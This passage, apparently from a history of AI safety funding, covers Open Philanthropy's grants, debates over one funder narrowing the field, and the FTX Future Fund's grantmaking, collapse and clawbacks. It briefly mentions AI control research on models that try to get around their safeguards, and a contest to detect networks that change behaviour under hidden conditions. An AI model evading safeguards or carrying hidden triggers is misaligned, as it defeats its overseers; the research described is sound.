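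Prestige is harder to buy, so Open Philanthropy mostly funded people and institutions that already had it. In 2016 it gave about $5.6 million to launch the Center for Human-Compatible AI at the University of California, Berkeley. The center's leader, Stuart Russell, co-wrote the standard textbook on artificial intelligence and had already warned publicly about advanced AI. He fits Frickel and Gross's first proposition very well, as a high-status scientist with a complaint about the direction of his field. The grant let him train students and hire researchers to work on that complaint, and students could study the subject without leaving a leading computer science department.

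The fellowships for doctoral students worked on the same principle but cost less. Open Philanthropy's *Open Phil AI Fellowship* lists grants of $1 million to $2.3 million for each class from 2019 to 2022, about $7.5 million in all. Fellows remained doctoral students in established departments, so their degrees would be worth as much as anyone else's even if AI safety turned out to be a fad. That matters to young researchers deciding whether to join a contentious movement.

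In 2019 Open Philanthropy gave $55 million over five years to found the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University. Its first director, Jason Matheny, had run the research agency of the US intelligence services. CSET compiles data on AI investment, semiconductors and government policy for officials, researchers and journalists. Much of this would interest defense analysts who aren't worried about AI takeover, which probably helped CSET in Washington. Georgetown's name also gave CSET an immediate reputation that a new think tank might need decades to build.

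Redwood Research, a nonprofit laboratory founded in 2021 without university backing, pioneered AI control, the study of how to use a model safely even if it is trying to get around its safeguards. Open Philanthropy's yearly support rose from $9.4 million in 2021 to $10.7 million in 2022, then fell to $5.3 million in 2023, according to *A Genealogy of AI Safety*. The only other large grant listed there is $6.6 million from the FTX Future Fund in 2022, so Open Philanthropy gave nearly four-fifths of the two funders' total. By 2026, Open Philanthropy's staff had recommended more than $70 million for Redwood over two years, a yearly rate about four times the earlier average.

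Redwood's ideas have spread beyond its staff. Researchers at the UK government's AI Security Institute now work on AI control, and they would continue if Redwood closed. Redwood's staff would be worse off than Russell, who would still be a professor at Berkeley.

### The OpenAI grant

The $30 million that Open Philanthropy gave OpenAI in March 2017 doesn't fit any of these categories well. It was general support for a laboratory trying to build advanced AI. It made up about 70% of Open Philanthropy's AI safety spending that year and, if all three yearly installments arrived, roughly a fifth of the donations OpenAI reported receiving as a nonprofit. OpenAI already had some very rich backers and might well have raised the money elsewhere.

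Open Philanthropy expected most of the benefit to come from its partnership with OpenAI rather than from the work the money would pay for. Holden Karnofsky, the GiveWell co-founder who then ran Open Philanthropy, joined OpenAI's board. There he could influence how a leading laboratory handled safety, and Open Philanthropy could learn about the technology from people building it.

The public write-up of the grant disclosed that two OpenAI researchers, Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, were technical advisers to Open Philanthropy and lived in the same house as Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister, Daniela. A public agency would normally expect an official with such close ties to stay out of the decision.

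Disclosure let outsiders judge the grant for themselves, but it didn't make Open Philanthropy's own judgment more independent. The ties have an innocent explanation, since few people worked seriously on the safety of advanced AI in 2017, and many of them knew each other socially. A grantmaker that avoided consulting friends would have had few experts left. But this is also why it matters that the field had one dominant funder. If there had been several large funders, another one, whose staff didn't share a house with OpenAI's researchers, could have assessed the organization.

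It is hard to say what the board seat achieved. By the time Karnofsky left the board in 2021, OpenAI had created a for-profit arm and the Amodeis had left to start Anthropic.

### Luke Muehlhauser's reading of the sociology

At least one person at Open Philanthropy, Luke Muehlhauser, knew the sociology of scientific movements very well. In 2014, when he was running MIRI, he interviewed Frickel and asked who might eventually use the theory to solve practical problems. Frickel answered that it could be "something like a recipe" for changing the intellectual landscape, though an unfinished one. He thought the most obvious users would be academic experts who wanted to redirect research in their own fields.

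Muehlhauser was not an academic, but he became a user of this kind after moving to Open Philanthropy in 2015. He worked on field-building there and later led the grantmaking on AI governance, meaning the policies and institutions that control how people develop and use AI. Berger and Oehlsen's quotation on regulation came from his 2020 post. Open Philanthropy's *Our AI governance grantmaking so far* describes these grants, which funded scholarships, career advice for people interested in AI policy, and training for officials through CSET and the Wilson Center in Washington.

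Muehlhauser also wrote the historical study of field-building that Open Philanthropy published in 2017. He looked at the early growth of fields and movements such as bioethics, geriatrics, environmentalism and the conservative legal movement, and concluded that funders had already tried most of the obvious methods, which often worked. Philanthropists can build an academic field by paying for conferences, fellowships, courses, professorships and research centers, and a community of advocates by paying for student clubs, local meetings and popular media.

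Two of his cases, cryonics (freezing the dead in the hope of reviving them) and molecular nanotechnology (building things atom by atom), were failures, or at least disappointments. Their early promoters won a lot of popular attention before they had done much technical work, which irritated the cryobiologists and chemists whose support they most needed. The lesson for AI safety would be to win over machine learning researchers early. The grants to Berkeley and to doctoral students fit that advice, although the study can't have inspired the Berkeley grant, which came a year earlier.

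There is also no good evidence that Frickel and Gross's theory shaped particular grants, since someone who had never read any sociology might have paid for fellowships and a university center too. Muehlhauser's study is weak evidence that the methods work, because he chose his cases and had no comparable set of fields that funders had left alone. Frickel had warned about this limitation of case studies in the 2014 interview and asked for explicitly comparative research.

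### Whether one funder narrowed the field

*An Overview of the AI Safety Funding Situation* counts $63.6 million in AI safety grants from Open Philanthropy in 2024, or 57% of an estimated total of $111.2 million. Open Philanthropy's influence was greater than that share suggests, because it also funded other grantmakers. In 2022 it supplied about 40% of the budget of the Long-Term Future Fund, where many individuals and small projects apply. An applicant whom Open Philanthropy turned down could therefore still receive Moskovitz and Tuna's money through that fund. Open Philanthropy also contributed $5 million to a $20 million safety program at the National Science Foundation, the US government's main funder of basic research outside medicine.

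Ahmed and colleagues, the ethnographers who called AI safety an epistemic community, argued that the practices that build the community also produce its knowledge. They examined web forums, career advising, prize competitions, forecasting and research, and Open Philanthropy has funded all of these. A student might take an online course from BlueDot Impact, get career advice from 80,000 Hours, train at MATS and find a job at Redwood. Open Philanthropy has helped pay for every step. Nobody tells her what to think, but at each stage she learns which problems the people ahead of her consider serious, and she knows who funds those people.

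Campos and Schiff put more weight on culture. They repeat the charge, from a 2023 article by Seth Lazar and Alondra Nelson, that AI safety is a "near-monoculture", and they partly blame the rationalists, a subculture that formed around Yudkowsky's writings and the blog LessWrong. The subculture predates Open Philanthropy's first AI grant and prizes quantitative reasoning and a willingness to accept uncomfortable conclusions.

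If the culture came first, the funder didn't create the field's narrowness, though it may have sustained it by paying people who already thought alike. A second or third billionaire who had also spent years reading LessWrong would do little to broaden the field.

What happened to two research programs gives a rough test of the funder's power. Agent foundations, MIRI's old specialty, is the mathematical study of idealized reasoning machines. 80,000 Hours listed most of this work as falling below Open Philanthropy's funding bar. The field has faded since about 2021, and MIRI turned from technical research to communications and policy in 2024. *A Genealogy of AI Safety* suggests that donors lost interest once large language models made experiments on real systems possible. But many researchers lost interest for the same reason, so the funder may have followed opinion in the field rather than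 led it.

By contrast, the *Genealogy* found only about $1 million in grants specifically for interpretability, yet counted 657 papers on it in 2025, up from 69 in 2021. The dollar figure surely misses a lot, because general support for an organization can also pay for interpretability research. But AI companies and universities had their own reasons to do this research, so it could grow without a philanthropist's approval. Open Philanthropy's decision not to fund an idea probably matters most when no company or university department wants to pursue it either.

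The criticism became much more public in October 2023, when Politico reported on Open Philanthropy's influence in Washington. Open Philanthropy was paying, through the nonprofit Horizon Institute for Public Service, the salaries of fellows who worked on AI in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. Some of those offices were drafting AI legislation. Critics told Politico that the fellows drew lawmakers' attention to speculative catastrophes and away from present harms such as bias. They also worried that the rules the network favored, such as licensing, would benefit the leading AI companies, and they pointed to Open Philanthropy's ties to OpenAI and Anthropic.

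Outside groups have paid for fellows in Congress for decades, and scientific societies run well-known programs of this kind. Legislators need advice on technologies they know little about. The AI fellows were different because one donor couple paid for them and also for many of the experts they would naturally call. Jenkins and Eckert's study of the civil rights movement would lead one to expect this kind of steering by selection. A funder with no control over what a fellow writes can still influence policy by increasing the number of people worried about catastrophe among those advising Congress.

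Berger and Oehlsen reply that Open Philanthropy has deliberately funded people who disagree with it and with each other. They cite two groups it funded that studied whether language models could help someone start an epidemic. One found that models could help people with little laboratory training develop new pathogens, while the other, the research organization RAND, found no substantial increase in the risk of a biological attack. Open Philanthropy also ran an essay contest to change its mind about AI risk, and gave the top prize to a paper that strongly challenged its views at the time.

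The examples are good evidence that the grantmaker doesn't just buy the answers it wants, but weaker evidence about its choice of questions, since both biology studies concern a catastrophe that Open Philanthropy already thought important. Berger and Oehlsen are open about focusing on worst-case risks, and they are often skeptical of rules aimed at smaller harms. A researcher who thinks the emphasis on catastrophe is a mistake can't expect much funding from them. Focusing on catastrophe is a reasonable choice for any one donor, but it shapes the field because this donor provides most of the money.

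### The appeal for other donors

By October 2025 Open Philanthropy openly agreed with part of the critics' case. In an appeal for more funders, it acknowledged that it and Good Ventures supplied a "concentrated share" of the philanthropic money in AI safety, and that other donors could correct its blind spots. As an example, it said that progress in AI had made technical safety research more valuable, but that it had been slow to act on this and was now catching up. Meanwhile a smaller pooled fund, the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund, had been making grants there independently.

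The appeal estimated that outside donors could typically find opportunities two to five times as cost-effective as Good Ventures' own marginal grants in AI safety. The estimate may be optimistic, since it was part of a request for money, but it is also an admission of how concentrated the field's funding was. In a field with many large funders, somebody would already have paid for work that good. Here it went unfunded because Good Ventures had turned it down, or because the group involved couldn't accept more of its money.

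Policy groups have particular reason to limit what they take. A conservative think tank is more persuasive when its donors are conservative, and a European group when its donors are European. 80,000 Hours noted that many think tanks outside the United States didn't want to appear influenced by an American organization. According to Coefficient Giving, many of its top grantees want less than half of their money to come from any single source.

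If a group limits Good Ventures to half of its budget, each dollar from another donor lets it accept one more dollar from Good Ventures. With a limit of 40%, each outside dollar lets it accept about 67 cents more. A group at the 50% limit that loses a $100,000 donor may also have to give up $100,000 from Good Ventures.

GiveWell, Open Philanthropy's former partner, has a much stricter arrangement, under which Coefficient Giving and Good Ventures together cover no more than 20% of its operating expenses. The AI safety movement as a whole could not have met such a limit in 2024, when 57% of its grant money came from Open Philanthropy.

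The grantmaker's partnerships team was by then advising more than 20 individual donors who gave significant amounts to AI safety. Open Philanthropy told applicants that each of the other philanthropists it advised on the issue gave far less than it did. Their money makes the field less dependent on one fortune, but if they all follow the same advice, the field still depends on the same few people's judgment. Tallinn's S-process has the opposite problem, because many people decide how to spend one man's money. A field is better protected when its donors also have separate advisers, and the appeal welcomed independent advisers such as Longview Philanthropy, which directed over $60 million in 2025.

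### A new name and a wider circle of donors

On November 18, 2025, Open Philanthropy became Coefficient Giving. Many outsiders had equated it with Good Ventures, which Coefficient Giving conceded was fair "given where we started". The new name was meant to signal that other donors were welcome. The old name also no longer fit because the organization had become less open as it grew. In its early years, it had published notes from nearly every conversation with an expert and written openly about the possible downsides of new hires.

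The main practical change was to turn its internal programs into funds that any large donor can join. Each fund now has its own page, which lists the contributors who agree to be named and features a selection of grants. These pages replaced the single central database, which the earlier counts of the grantmaker's AI grants relied on. Donors can more easily see what they would be joining, but outsiders may find it harder to total the grantmaker's spending.

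Good Ventures remained the largest contributor. Berger (2026), in *2025 Letter from the CEO*, reports that the organization directed over $1 billion in 2025 across all its causes, including more than $200 million from other donors, so Good Ventures supplied roughly four-fifths. According to The Chronicle of Philanthropy, outside donors had given more than $300 million by the time of the renaming, mostly to global health, so Good Ventures' share of the AI money was probably even higher.

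Grantees have also begun to advertise a wider range of supporters. FAR.AI, a nonprofit that does technical safety research, announced its 2025 fundraising in *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026). Its principal supporters included Coefficient Giving, Schmidt Sciences, the Survival and Flourishing Fund and CSET, the Georgetown center that Open Philanthropy had paid $55 million to create.

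## The FTX Future Fund, February to November 2022

For most of 2022 the movement seemed to have found a second patron on the scale of Moskovitz and Tuna. Sam Bankman-Fried, a cryptocurrency entrepreneur, had pledged to give away his whole fortune over time, which by one estimate had exceeded $22 billion (Fortune, 2022). His Future Fund committed more than $210 million in about six months.

### Where the money came from

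At 20, Bankman-Fried decided to "earn to give", which means choosing a well-paid career in order to donate the income. He worked as a trader and then started two companies. Alameda Research, founded in 2017, traded cryptocurrency on its own account. FTX, founded in 2019, was an exchange where customers deposited money and paid fees to trade.

Federal prosecutors accused Bankman-Fried of stealing billions of dollars that FTX was supposed to hold for its customers and using the money to cover Alameda's losses, according to the American Bankruptcy Institute's summary of a Reuters report (ABI 2023). Outsiders knew nothing of the alleged theft when the fund opened. A jury convicted him of fraud in November 2023.

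Even without the fraud, the fortune was less secure than the headline figure suggests, because much of it consisted of FTX shares and FTT, a token that FTX itself issued. As with Buterin's joke coins, nobody could have sold that much FTT at the market price.

Bankman-Fried gave through the FTX Foundation, which was started in February 2021 according to the EA Forum, the main discussion site for effective altruists. Caroline Ellison, who helped run Alameda, and the FTX executives Gary Wang and Nishad Singh also made major contributions. All four had made their money at FTX and Alameda.

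The foundation launched the Future Fund on February 28, 2022, to improve humanity's long-term prospects. The FTX Future Fund (2022) planned to give out at least $100 million that year and said it could "in principle" deploy up to $1 billion. Its interests included AI safety, preventing pandemics, better institutions and economic growth. Bankman-Fried said he hoped to donate "over a billion dollars" in the next few years, and more later (CryptoGlobe, 2022).

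The fund never disclosed an endowment. The $1 billion was what it had said it might be able to spend if the companies continued to do well, but readers sometimes took it for money the fund already held. *Future Fund*, a wiki page, quotes the blogger Scott Alexander writing that Bankman-Fried had donated $1 billion to the fund.

Nick Beckstead, who had previously made grants at Open Philanthropy, ran the fund. His first colleagues were Leopold Aschenbrenner, Ketan Ramakrishnan and Will MacAskill, an Oxford philosopher and co-founder of effective altruism. When a commenter asked how the new fund would differ from Open Philanthropy, the FTX Future Fund (2022) described its work as "highly continuous" with Open Philanthropy's. It also copied that organization's 10% limit on university overhead charges. The fund gave the movement a second source of money but added much less independent judgment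 about how to spend it.

### How the fund gave money away

Bankman-Fried's team wanted to find ways of giving that could scale to far larger sums, so it spent 2022 testing several at once. FTX Future Fund's *Future Fund June 2022 Update* (2022) gives results up to mid-June. The components don't add up exactly to the totals because of rounding.

| Method | Grants and investments | Millions of dollars | AI grants | AI, in millions of dollars |
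|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regranting | 168 | 31 | 60 | 11 |
| Open call | 69 | 27 | 15 | 5 |
| Staff-led | 25 | 73 | 1 | 5 |
| Total | 262 | 132 | 76 | 20 |

That is about 17 grants a week. Almost half of the grants were for less than $50,000, and these totaled only $2 million. The 41 grants of $500,000 or more totaled $109 million.

The fund held an open call during its first three weeks, which drew more than 1,700 applicants. It accepted 4% of them. It decided on all but roughly one in eight within about two weeks.

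The staff had hoped to attract technology founders who sympathized with the fund's aims but didn't yet work on them. Few came, and most of the promising applications were from effective altruists or people already in these fields. One commenter objected that three weeks was too short for an outsider with a full-time job to plan a project, so such founders may have existed but not applied. The test still suggests that a new fortune, even a well-advertised one, won't quickly bring in people from outside the movement.

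Through its regranting program, the fund gave over 100 people budgets, usually between $100,000 and a few million dollars, to make grants on their own judgment. It set aside more than $100 million for a six-month trial of the program. Another 50 or more people could recommend grants through a simplified form but had no budget.

Regranting was much quicker than Tallinn's S-process because a regrantor didn't have to compare a project with every other applicant or discuss it with a panel. The regrantor sent a recommendation to the staff, who checked it mainly for possible harm, conflicts of interest and effects on the community. They usually approved it within 72 hours.

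Regranting accounted for 60 of the 76 AI grants and $11 million, more than half of the AI money. One grant of $5 million went to Ought, which was building a research assistant out of a language model. The other 59 averaged about $100,000.

The staff liked regranting best. Most regrants went to opportunities they wouldn't otherwise have known about, and each dollar took less than half as much of their time as in the open call. But over half of the regrantors had made no grants by June. The staff also judged that about 80% of the money had gone to grants they would probably have made without deferring to the regrantor. This is reassuring about quality, as they intended, but it also suggests that regrantors were better at finding projects for the fund than at bringing in different tastes.

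The fund kept its list of regrantors private. Commenters on the June update mostly defended this, arguing that a public list would let applicants tailor their proposals to particular regrantors and leave regrantors unsure why people were being nice to them. One defender conceded that secrecy also had risks, including nepotism and too little accountability.

The 25 staff-led grants, which Future Fund staff identified themselves, averaged almost $3 million. The largest gave Longview Philanthropy $15 million to distribute to others, and the Centre for Effective Altruism got about $14 million for conferences, student groups and online resources. The staff expected other funders would have paid for the best of these projects anyway. If so, these grants, which made up more than half of the fund's early money, had less effect than their size suggests.

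**Prizes.** Several regrants paid for contests, including $250,000 for a contest to find tasks that larger language models do worse than smaller ones. In September, the fund announced its best-known prize, offering between $15,000 and $1.5 million for arguments that would substantially change its estimates about AI. At the time, it put the chance of human-level general AI by 2043 at 20%. If such AI arrived by 2070, it estimated a 15% chance that people would lose control of it, with catastrophic and permanent results.

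The prize addressed the danger that, when money is concentrated, one donor's mistaken belief can misdirect a whole field. The fund collapsed in November, before the December 23 deadline for entries, so it could not judge them.

### Reconciling the totals

Published totals for the fund differ, partly because they cover different periods. The $132 million figure runs to mid-June. ChainCatcher's *The FTX charity fund Future Fund has committed over $210 million* (2022) reports that by September 1 the staff had committed over $160 million and regrantors another $50 million or more. The often-repeated $160 million therefore leaves out the regrants. All these figures are commitments, some of which the fund never paid.

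The fund's support for AI safety is harder to measure because its public lists were incomplete. In late July they showed 112 grants and investments, fewer than half the number the fund had reported in June. One reader also noticed that a $470,000 grant to a charity incubator, listed at the end of August, had since disappeared.

Of those 112 entries, 32 were plainly for AI safety, and they total about $12.4 million. Adding $6.6 million for Redwood Research, which wasn't on the July lists, brings the named grants to roughly $19 million. The lists also omitted $6.5 million for the Center for AI Safety and $1.25 million for the Alignment Research Center. With those, and allowing for some overlap, the named total is about $26 million.

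A broader estimate from the fund's grants database is $32 million for February to August. *Cryptocurrency Unsafe for AI*, a newsletter article drawing on New York Times reporting, gives a similar figure of $30 million. It also says FTX and its associates had given or promised more than $530 million to over 70 AI-related organizations, but $500 million of that was FTX's investment in Anthropic.

Even $30 million was a lot for this field, and well above what Tallinn's Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended for all its causes that year.

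### What the AI safety grants supplied

The Center for AI Safety, a new San Francisco nonprofit, put much of its effort into interesting ordinary machine learning researchers in safety. It received its FTX money between May and September, according to PYMNTS's *FTX Seeks Answers on Sam Bankman-Fried’s Payment to AI Nonprofit*. The fund also set aside up to $490,000 for a nine-week summer course in which the center taught machine learning and safety to as many as 100 students. In Frickel and Gross's terms, these grants supplied an organization and a place to win recruits.

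Two much smaller grants paid for prizes at major machine learning conferences. One funded a $50,000 contest in which entrants tried to detect whether a neural network would suddenly change its behavior under certain hidden conditions. The other funded $30,000 in prizes for papers on making models hard to fool. Such prizes gain prestige from the conference, and researchers could compete for them without joining the movement.

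Redwood's $6.6 million would have paid for jobs at a laboratory that already existed, but Redwood never received it.

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) was much more financially secure. Paul Christiano, who had advised Open Philanthropy when it made its OpenAI grant, had founded ARC in 2021 to do theoretical research. Its $1.25 million FTX grant had mostly served as a reserve. ARC's *Funding from FTX* (2022) explains that ARC had spent little of the money by the time FTX failed and had other supporters willing to fill the gap.

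Lionel Levine, a mathematician at Cornell University, applied through the open call and won $1.5 million for himself, his students and his collaborators to work on alignment theory. The fund singled this out as a proposal it might not otherwise have considered. Like Templeton's biologists, Levine would keep his post if the money stopped, though his students and collaborators might have to find other support.

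Levine was one of several academics the fund supported. About $4 million of the $12.4 million on the July lists went to people at universities, including Berkeley, Utah, Cambridge and Chalmers in Sweden. The academic share falls to about 15% if the total also includes the money for Redwood, the Center for AI Safety and ARC. That is still several times the share that the Survival and Flourishing Fund gave to named universities in 2025.

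Grants to individuals paid for short periods of work or study. One researcher received $37,500 for three months of work on AI safety, a rate of $150,000 a year, and another received $42,600 for four months' salary and computing. More than 20 university students got between $3,000 and $20,000 for summer research or study, mostly in AI safety. A summer grant can help someone find out whether they are good at research, but it does not support a career.

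### Acting on money that hadn't arrived

The fund tried to make people more ambitious. It said it was especially keen on projects that could eventually spend tens or hundreds of millions of dollars a year, and its application form asked how much a project could use annually at its largest. Some applicants responded by asking for tens or hundreds of millions of dollars immediately, but the staff had wanted projects that started small and grew once they had shown results.

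A project that starts small in order to grow needs more money later, and the Future Fund encouraged people to expect it. Part of a regrantor's pay depended on whether the fund went on to support projects the regrantor had seeded, so regrantors had a reason to look for projects the fund would keep funding.

Scott Alexander described them as people tasked with starting "organizations that should exist but don't". One such organization was Apart Research, which began with $95,000 to share research ideas and bring newcomers into AI safety. Other grants paid for new hires or for several years of work. For example, the Federation of American Scientists got $1 million for a researcher and an assistant to work on AI policy and skilled immigration for three years.

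By June the fund had also made more than 30 grants for training or career changes, ranging from $1,450 to $175,000. In the best-documented case, which was in biosecurity, a regrantor read a paper on the Biological Weapons Convention by Braden Leach, a Berkeley law student, and offered to pay him to work on the subject full-time. Leach soon had to answer a job offer from a law firm. The fund approved $175,000 within 24 hours, and he turned the firm down.

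The grant clearly changed what someone did, and the case shows how valuable speed can be. The recipient bore the risk, since a person who has declined a permanent job can't easily get it back when the grant ends.

One regrantor wrote that a grant had led somebody from the startup world to found a nonprofit. The same regrantor had become "much less complacent" and now tried to make useful things happen when nobody else was doing them. Another encouraged people to start projects even when a different funder would suit them better, so the fund was also creating demand for other donors' money.

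It is difficult to say how much of this activity would have happened without the fund. The fund's own examples are naturally the successes. ARC had no reason to flatter FTX after the collapse, when it wrote of groups that had spent the money on projects "they wouldn't have done if not for FTX". That supports the idea that the funding had a real effect, though ARC didn't say how many groups it meant.

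Expected money can also change other funders' decisions. Suppose a grantmaker has $10 million and ranks projects from best to worst. If it expects a newcomer to fund many of the best ones soon, it can spend its money further down the list or stop saving for later years. By 2022 people in the movement expected the Future Fund to add several hundred million dollars a year. Anyone who planned on that basis was exposed to FTX, even if they had never received money from it.

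### Questions about the donor

University administrators were among those who asked basic questions about the foundation at the time. Administrators at Berkeley wanted its address, full name and charitable status in the Bahamas, where FTX had its headquarters. An official at the University of California, Santa Cruz, asked in a forum comment for details to register it as a sponsor, and readers voted the comment down. The University of California, Irvine, needed proof that the foundation was a charity under US tax law before it could charge the lower overhead rate, and wrote that "we have been unable to confirm the 501(c)(3) status".

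These were routine inquiries, not predictions of fraud. A satisfactory answer would have shown that the foundation was a charity but revealed nothing about Alameda's debts. Professional investors with far better access to FTX's accounts had valued the exchange at $32 billion.

Other commenters worried about how the fund would choose proposals. One pointed out that a small team judging many short proposals quickly might favor famous universities and well-known effective altruist groups. The concern was reasonable, but the commenter assumed the fund would have money to distribute.

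Grantees had no realistic way to detect the fraud, but they could have seen how much the fund depended on FTX. The fund's announcement named its four donors, and anyone could look up where they worked. Cryptocurrency prices fell sharply in the spring and summer of 2022, while the fund was making most of its grants. A cautious grantee might have concluded that a three-year plan that relied on FTX needed a second funder, even if Bankman-Fried was honest.

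### November 2 to November 11

On November 2, the news site CoinDesk reported on a private document that listed Alameda's assets and debts as of June 30. Alameda had $14.6 billion in assets on paper, the largest of which was FTT, and owed about $8 billion. The two companies were supposed to be separate, but the failure of either could cause the other to fail. If FTX got into trouble, the price of FTT would fall, and Alameda would lose much of what it needed to pay its debts.

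On Sunday, November 6, Changpeng Zhao, the head of the rival exchange Binance, announced that the company would sell its large holding of FTT. Ellison replied that the leaked document covered only some of Alameda's assets and offered to buy the tokens at $22 each. Customers began taking their money out of FTX.

On Monday, Bankman-Fried tweeted that FTX and its assets were fine. Customers kept making withdrawals, which by then totaled billions of dollars. FTX could not pay them all because it had already spent, invested, given away or promised much of the money they had deposited.

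FTX stopped processing customer withdrawals on Tuesday, November 8. The same day, Binance signed a nonbinding letter of intent to buy FTX's non-US business. For some hours it looked as if customers might get their money back, but FTX's token, FTT, still lost most of its value.

Binance withdrew on Wednesday after looking at FTX's books, citing reports that FTX had mishandled customer funds.

On November 10, the securities regulator in the Bahamas froze the assets of FTX's local subsidiary, and Beckstead and his colleagues resigned the same day. In *The FTX Future Fund Team Has Resigned*, Beckstead (2022) warned grantees that the fund would probably be unable to honor many of its commitments. Reynolds (2022) reported the next morning, in *Team behind Sam Bankman-Fried’s charity FTX Future Fund have quit*, that the team condemned any "deception or dishonesty" by FTX's leaders and was "devastated"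 about the grants. The team members offered to help grantees in a personal capacity but could no longer fund them.

FTX, Alameda and about 130 affiliated companies filed for bankruptcy on November 11. Bankman-Fried stepped down as chief executive, and John J. Ray III, a specialist in failed companies, took over.

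## After the collapse: lost grants, repayments and replacement money

FTX's bankruptcy hurt the AI safety movement. The Future Fund stopped paying grants it had promised, and FTX's new managers could demand money back even from grantees who had already spent it. Effective altruism also lost standing because its best-known donor soon faced fraud charges. The movement's other big donors had already become much poorer on paper during 2022.

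### Promises and expectations

Some grantees, such as Redwood Research, never received the money they had been promised. Multiyear grants ended partway through. The investigative news organization ProPublica (2022) had expected $5 million over three years from the Bankman-Fried family's foundation to report on biosecurity and pandemics. It had received $1.6 million when FTX failed, and soon promised to return it.

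A grantee with a binding agreement could ask the bankruptcy court for the unpaid part of its grant, but only as an unsecured creditor, one with no collateral. In *Thoughts on legal concerns surrounding the FTX situation* (2022), Open Philanthropy's managing counsel warned that there might be nothing left for such creditors, "especially ones that are not depositors on the exchanges". Even a nonprofit with a good claim would wait a long time for the money while still having to pay its staff every month.

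Organizations had no claim to money that FTX had only led them to expect. Lightcone Infrastructure, which runs the LessWrong forum, bought a hotel in Berkeley for $16.5 million to turn into a conference campus. The sale closed on November 4, 2022, a week before the bankruptcy. Habryka (2024) writes in *(The) Lightcone is nothing without its people* that FTX never gave Lightcone money directly for the campus but encouraged it to "expand aggressively". After the collapse, Lightcone had to pay for about $6 million of renovation and $1 million a year in interest without FTX's support.

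### How a bankruptcy estate takes back gifts

When a company goes bankrupt, its remaining assets form an estate, which the court divides among the people it owes. The estate's lawyers can also recover some payments made before the bankruptcy, which is called clawback. Without this power, a failing company could pay favored creditors first or give everything away. Open Philanthropy's counsel described two main kinds of clawback.

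The more common kind is a preference claim, which covers payments made in the 90 days before the filing. Suppose a failing company owes ten suppliers $1 million each and pays one of them in full the week before it files. The other nine then share whatever remains. A preference claim lets the estate take back the $1 million and divide it among all ten. For FTX, the 90 days began around August 11, 2022.

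The other kind, a fraudulent transfer claim, reaches back two years under federal law and sometimes longer under state law. Those two years covered the Future Fund's entire existence. Despite the name, the recipient may have done nothing wrong. The estate can win by proving either that the company meant to cheat its creditors or that it was insolvent and got less than "reasonably equivalent value" for its money.

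The second test is hard on charities because a gift brings the giver little of financial value. Some grantees hoped that the research they had done with FTX's money would count. A commenter on the counsel's post doubted it. AI safety research may be valuable to the world, but it doesn't put money back into FTX for the creditors. Another commenter suggested, rather cynically, that FTX had received a better reputation in exchange. A commenter on *Process for returning FTX funds announced*, a discussion of how to give the money back voluntarily, likewise couldn't see what value the foundation had given FTX in return.

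Many grantees focused mainly on the 90-day limit. *An Overview of the AI Safety Funding Situation* leaves out grants made after August 1 on the grounds that many later donations had to be returned. But the estate also pursued much earlier payments, including grants from March and May 2022, so an early payment date protected grantees less than they might have hoped.

The estate had two years from the filing to sue. *The FTX bankruptcy statute of limitations has expired* reports that the deadline passed in November 2024, apparently without an extension. A letter demanding repayment didn't pause the two-year period, but an agreement between the grantee and the estate could. Recipients abroad might still face claims under their own countries' laws. A grantee in New Zealand, where the limit is six years, considered this unlikely for a small grant. Another recipient of a small grant waited until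 the deadline had passed and then donated all of it to charities for the global poor.

### Ten months of money, or five

Until that deadline passed, a nonprofit that had not heard from the estate had to decide how much of its bank balance it could safely spend. This decision was hardest for groups that had relied heavily on one donor.

Suppose a nonprofit spends $100,000 a month and raises the same amount, 60% of it from one donor. It has $600,000 in the bank. If the donor disappears, it still raises $40,000 a month, so its savings shrink by $60,000 a month and last ten months. If it sets aside $300,000 in case the estate demands repayment, the remaining $300,000 lasts five months.

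Five months isn't long to find a new major donor, and the estate had 24 months to decide whether to sue. The nonprofit could therefore close with $300,000 still in its account, set aside for a repayment demand that might never come. It could stretch the five months to ten by cutting its spending to $70,000 a month, but a research group spends most of its money on people, so this would probably mean cutting jobs or pay.

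If the same donor had supplied 30% of the income, half the earlier share, and the nonprofit had set aside half as much, its savings would shrink by only $30,000 a month. It would have $450,000 to spend, enough for 15 months, which is three times as long to find another donor.

### What grantees paid back

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) was in the easier position because it had not spent most of its $1.25 million grant and had other supporters. ARC announced that the money "morally (if not legally)" belonged to FTX's customers or creditors, and set it aside. It said it might reconsider if they unexpectedly got all their money back. In 2024 it returned the grant, minus legal and administrative expenses.

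Effective Ventures repaid far more. Its two charities, one British and one American, legally housed the Centre for Effective Altruism, 80,000 Hours and several other projects. Zachary Robinson announced in *EV updates* that they had paid the FTX estate $26,786,503, exactly what they had received from FTX and its foundation in 2022.

The American charity paid about $22.5 million of this and the British one $4.2 million. According to a discussion in *Habryka's quick takes*, the estate gave up about $2.7 million that the companies of FTX's founders had sent the American charity in 2018 and 2019. Those payments were harder to reclaim, partly because Alameda may still have been solvent when it made them. Most of the American charity's 2022 money had been meant for the Centre for Effective Altruism and Longview Philanthropy, with about $750,000 for the Long-Term Future Fund. Robinson assured supporters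 that their new donations would not go to FTX's creditors.

In October 2023 the estate asked the court for a subpoena to find out more about at least $6.5 million that FTX had sent to the Center for AI Safety, according to Bloomberg Law's *FTX Moves to Subpoena AI Safety Group for Donation Information* (2023). The payments had begun in May 2022, so some fell outside the 90 days. According to crypto.news' *FTX probes $6.5m payments to Center for AI Safety*, the estate complained that the center still hadn't voluntarily accounted for the money after a phone call in August and emails in October. The estate had not yet sued for repayment.

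Lightcone had the hardest time. In 2024 the estate sued it and its parent, the Center for Applied Rationality, for $4.9 million, according to a news report preserved by the reference site Longterm Wiki. The docket in PacerMonitor's *FTX Trading Ltd. et al v. Center for Applied Rationality et al* (2024) also lists the FTX Foundation as a defendant. Habryka replied that Lightcone had received about $4 million in grants and had spent nearly all of it on the programs FTX wanted to support. The rest of the $4.9 million was a deposit FTX had paid on the hotel, money that he said Lightcone had never owned.

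Before the suit, Lightcone offered the estate about $700,000, most of what it had, and the estate turned this down without a counteroffer. The estate also accused Lightcone of ignoring attempts to get in touch. Habryka conceded that this was partly true. Every lawyer he interviewed had told him to wait, and he later thought the advice was probably a mistake.

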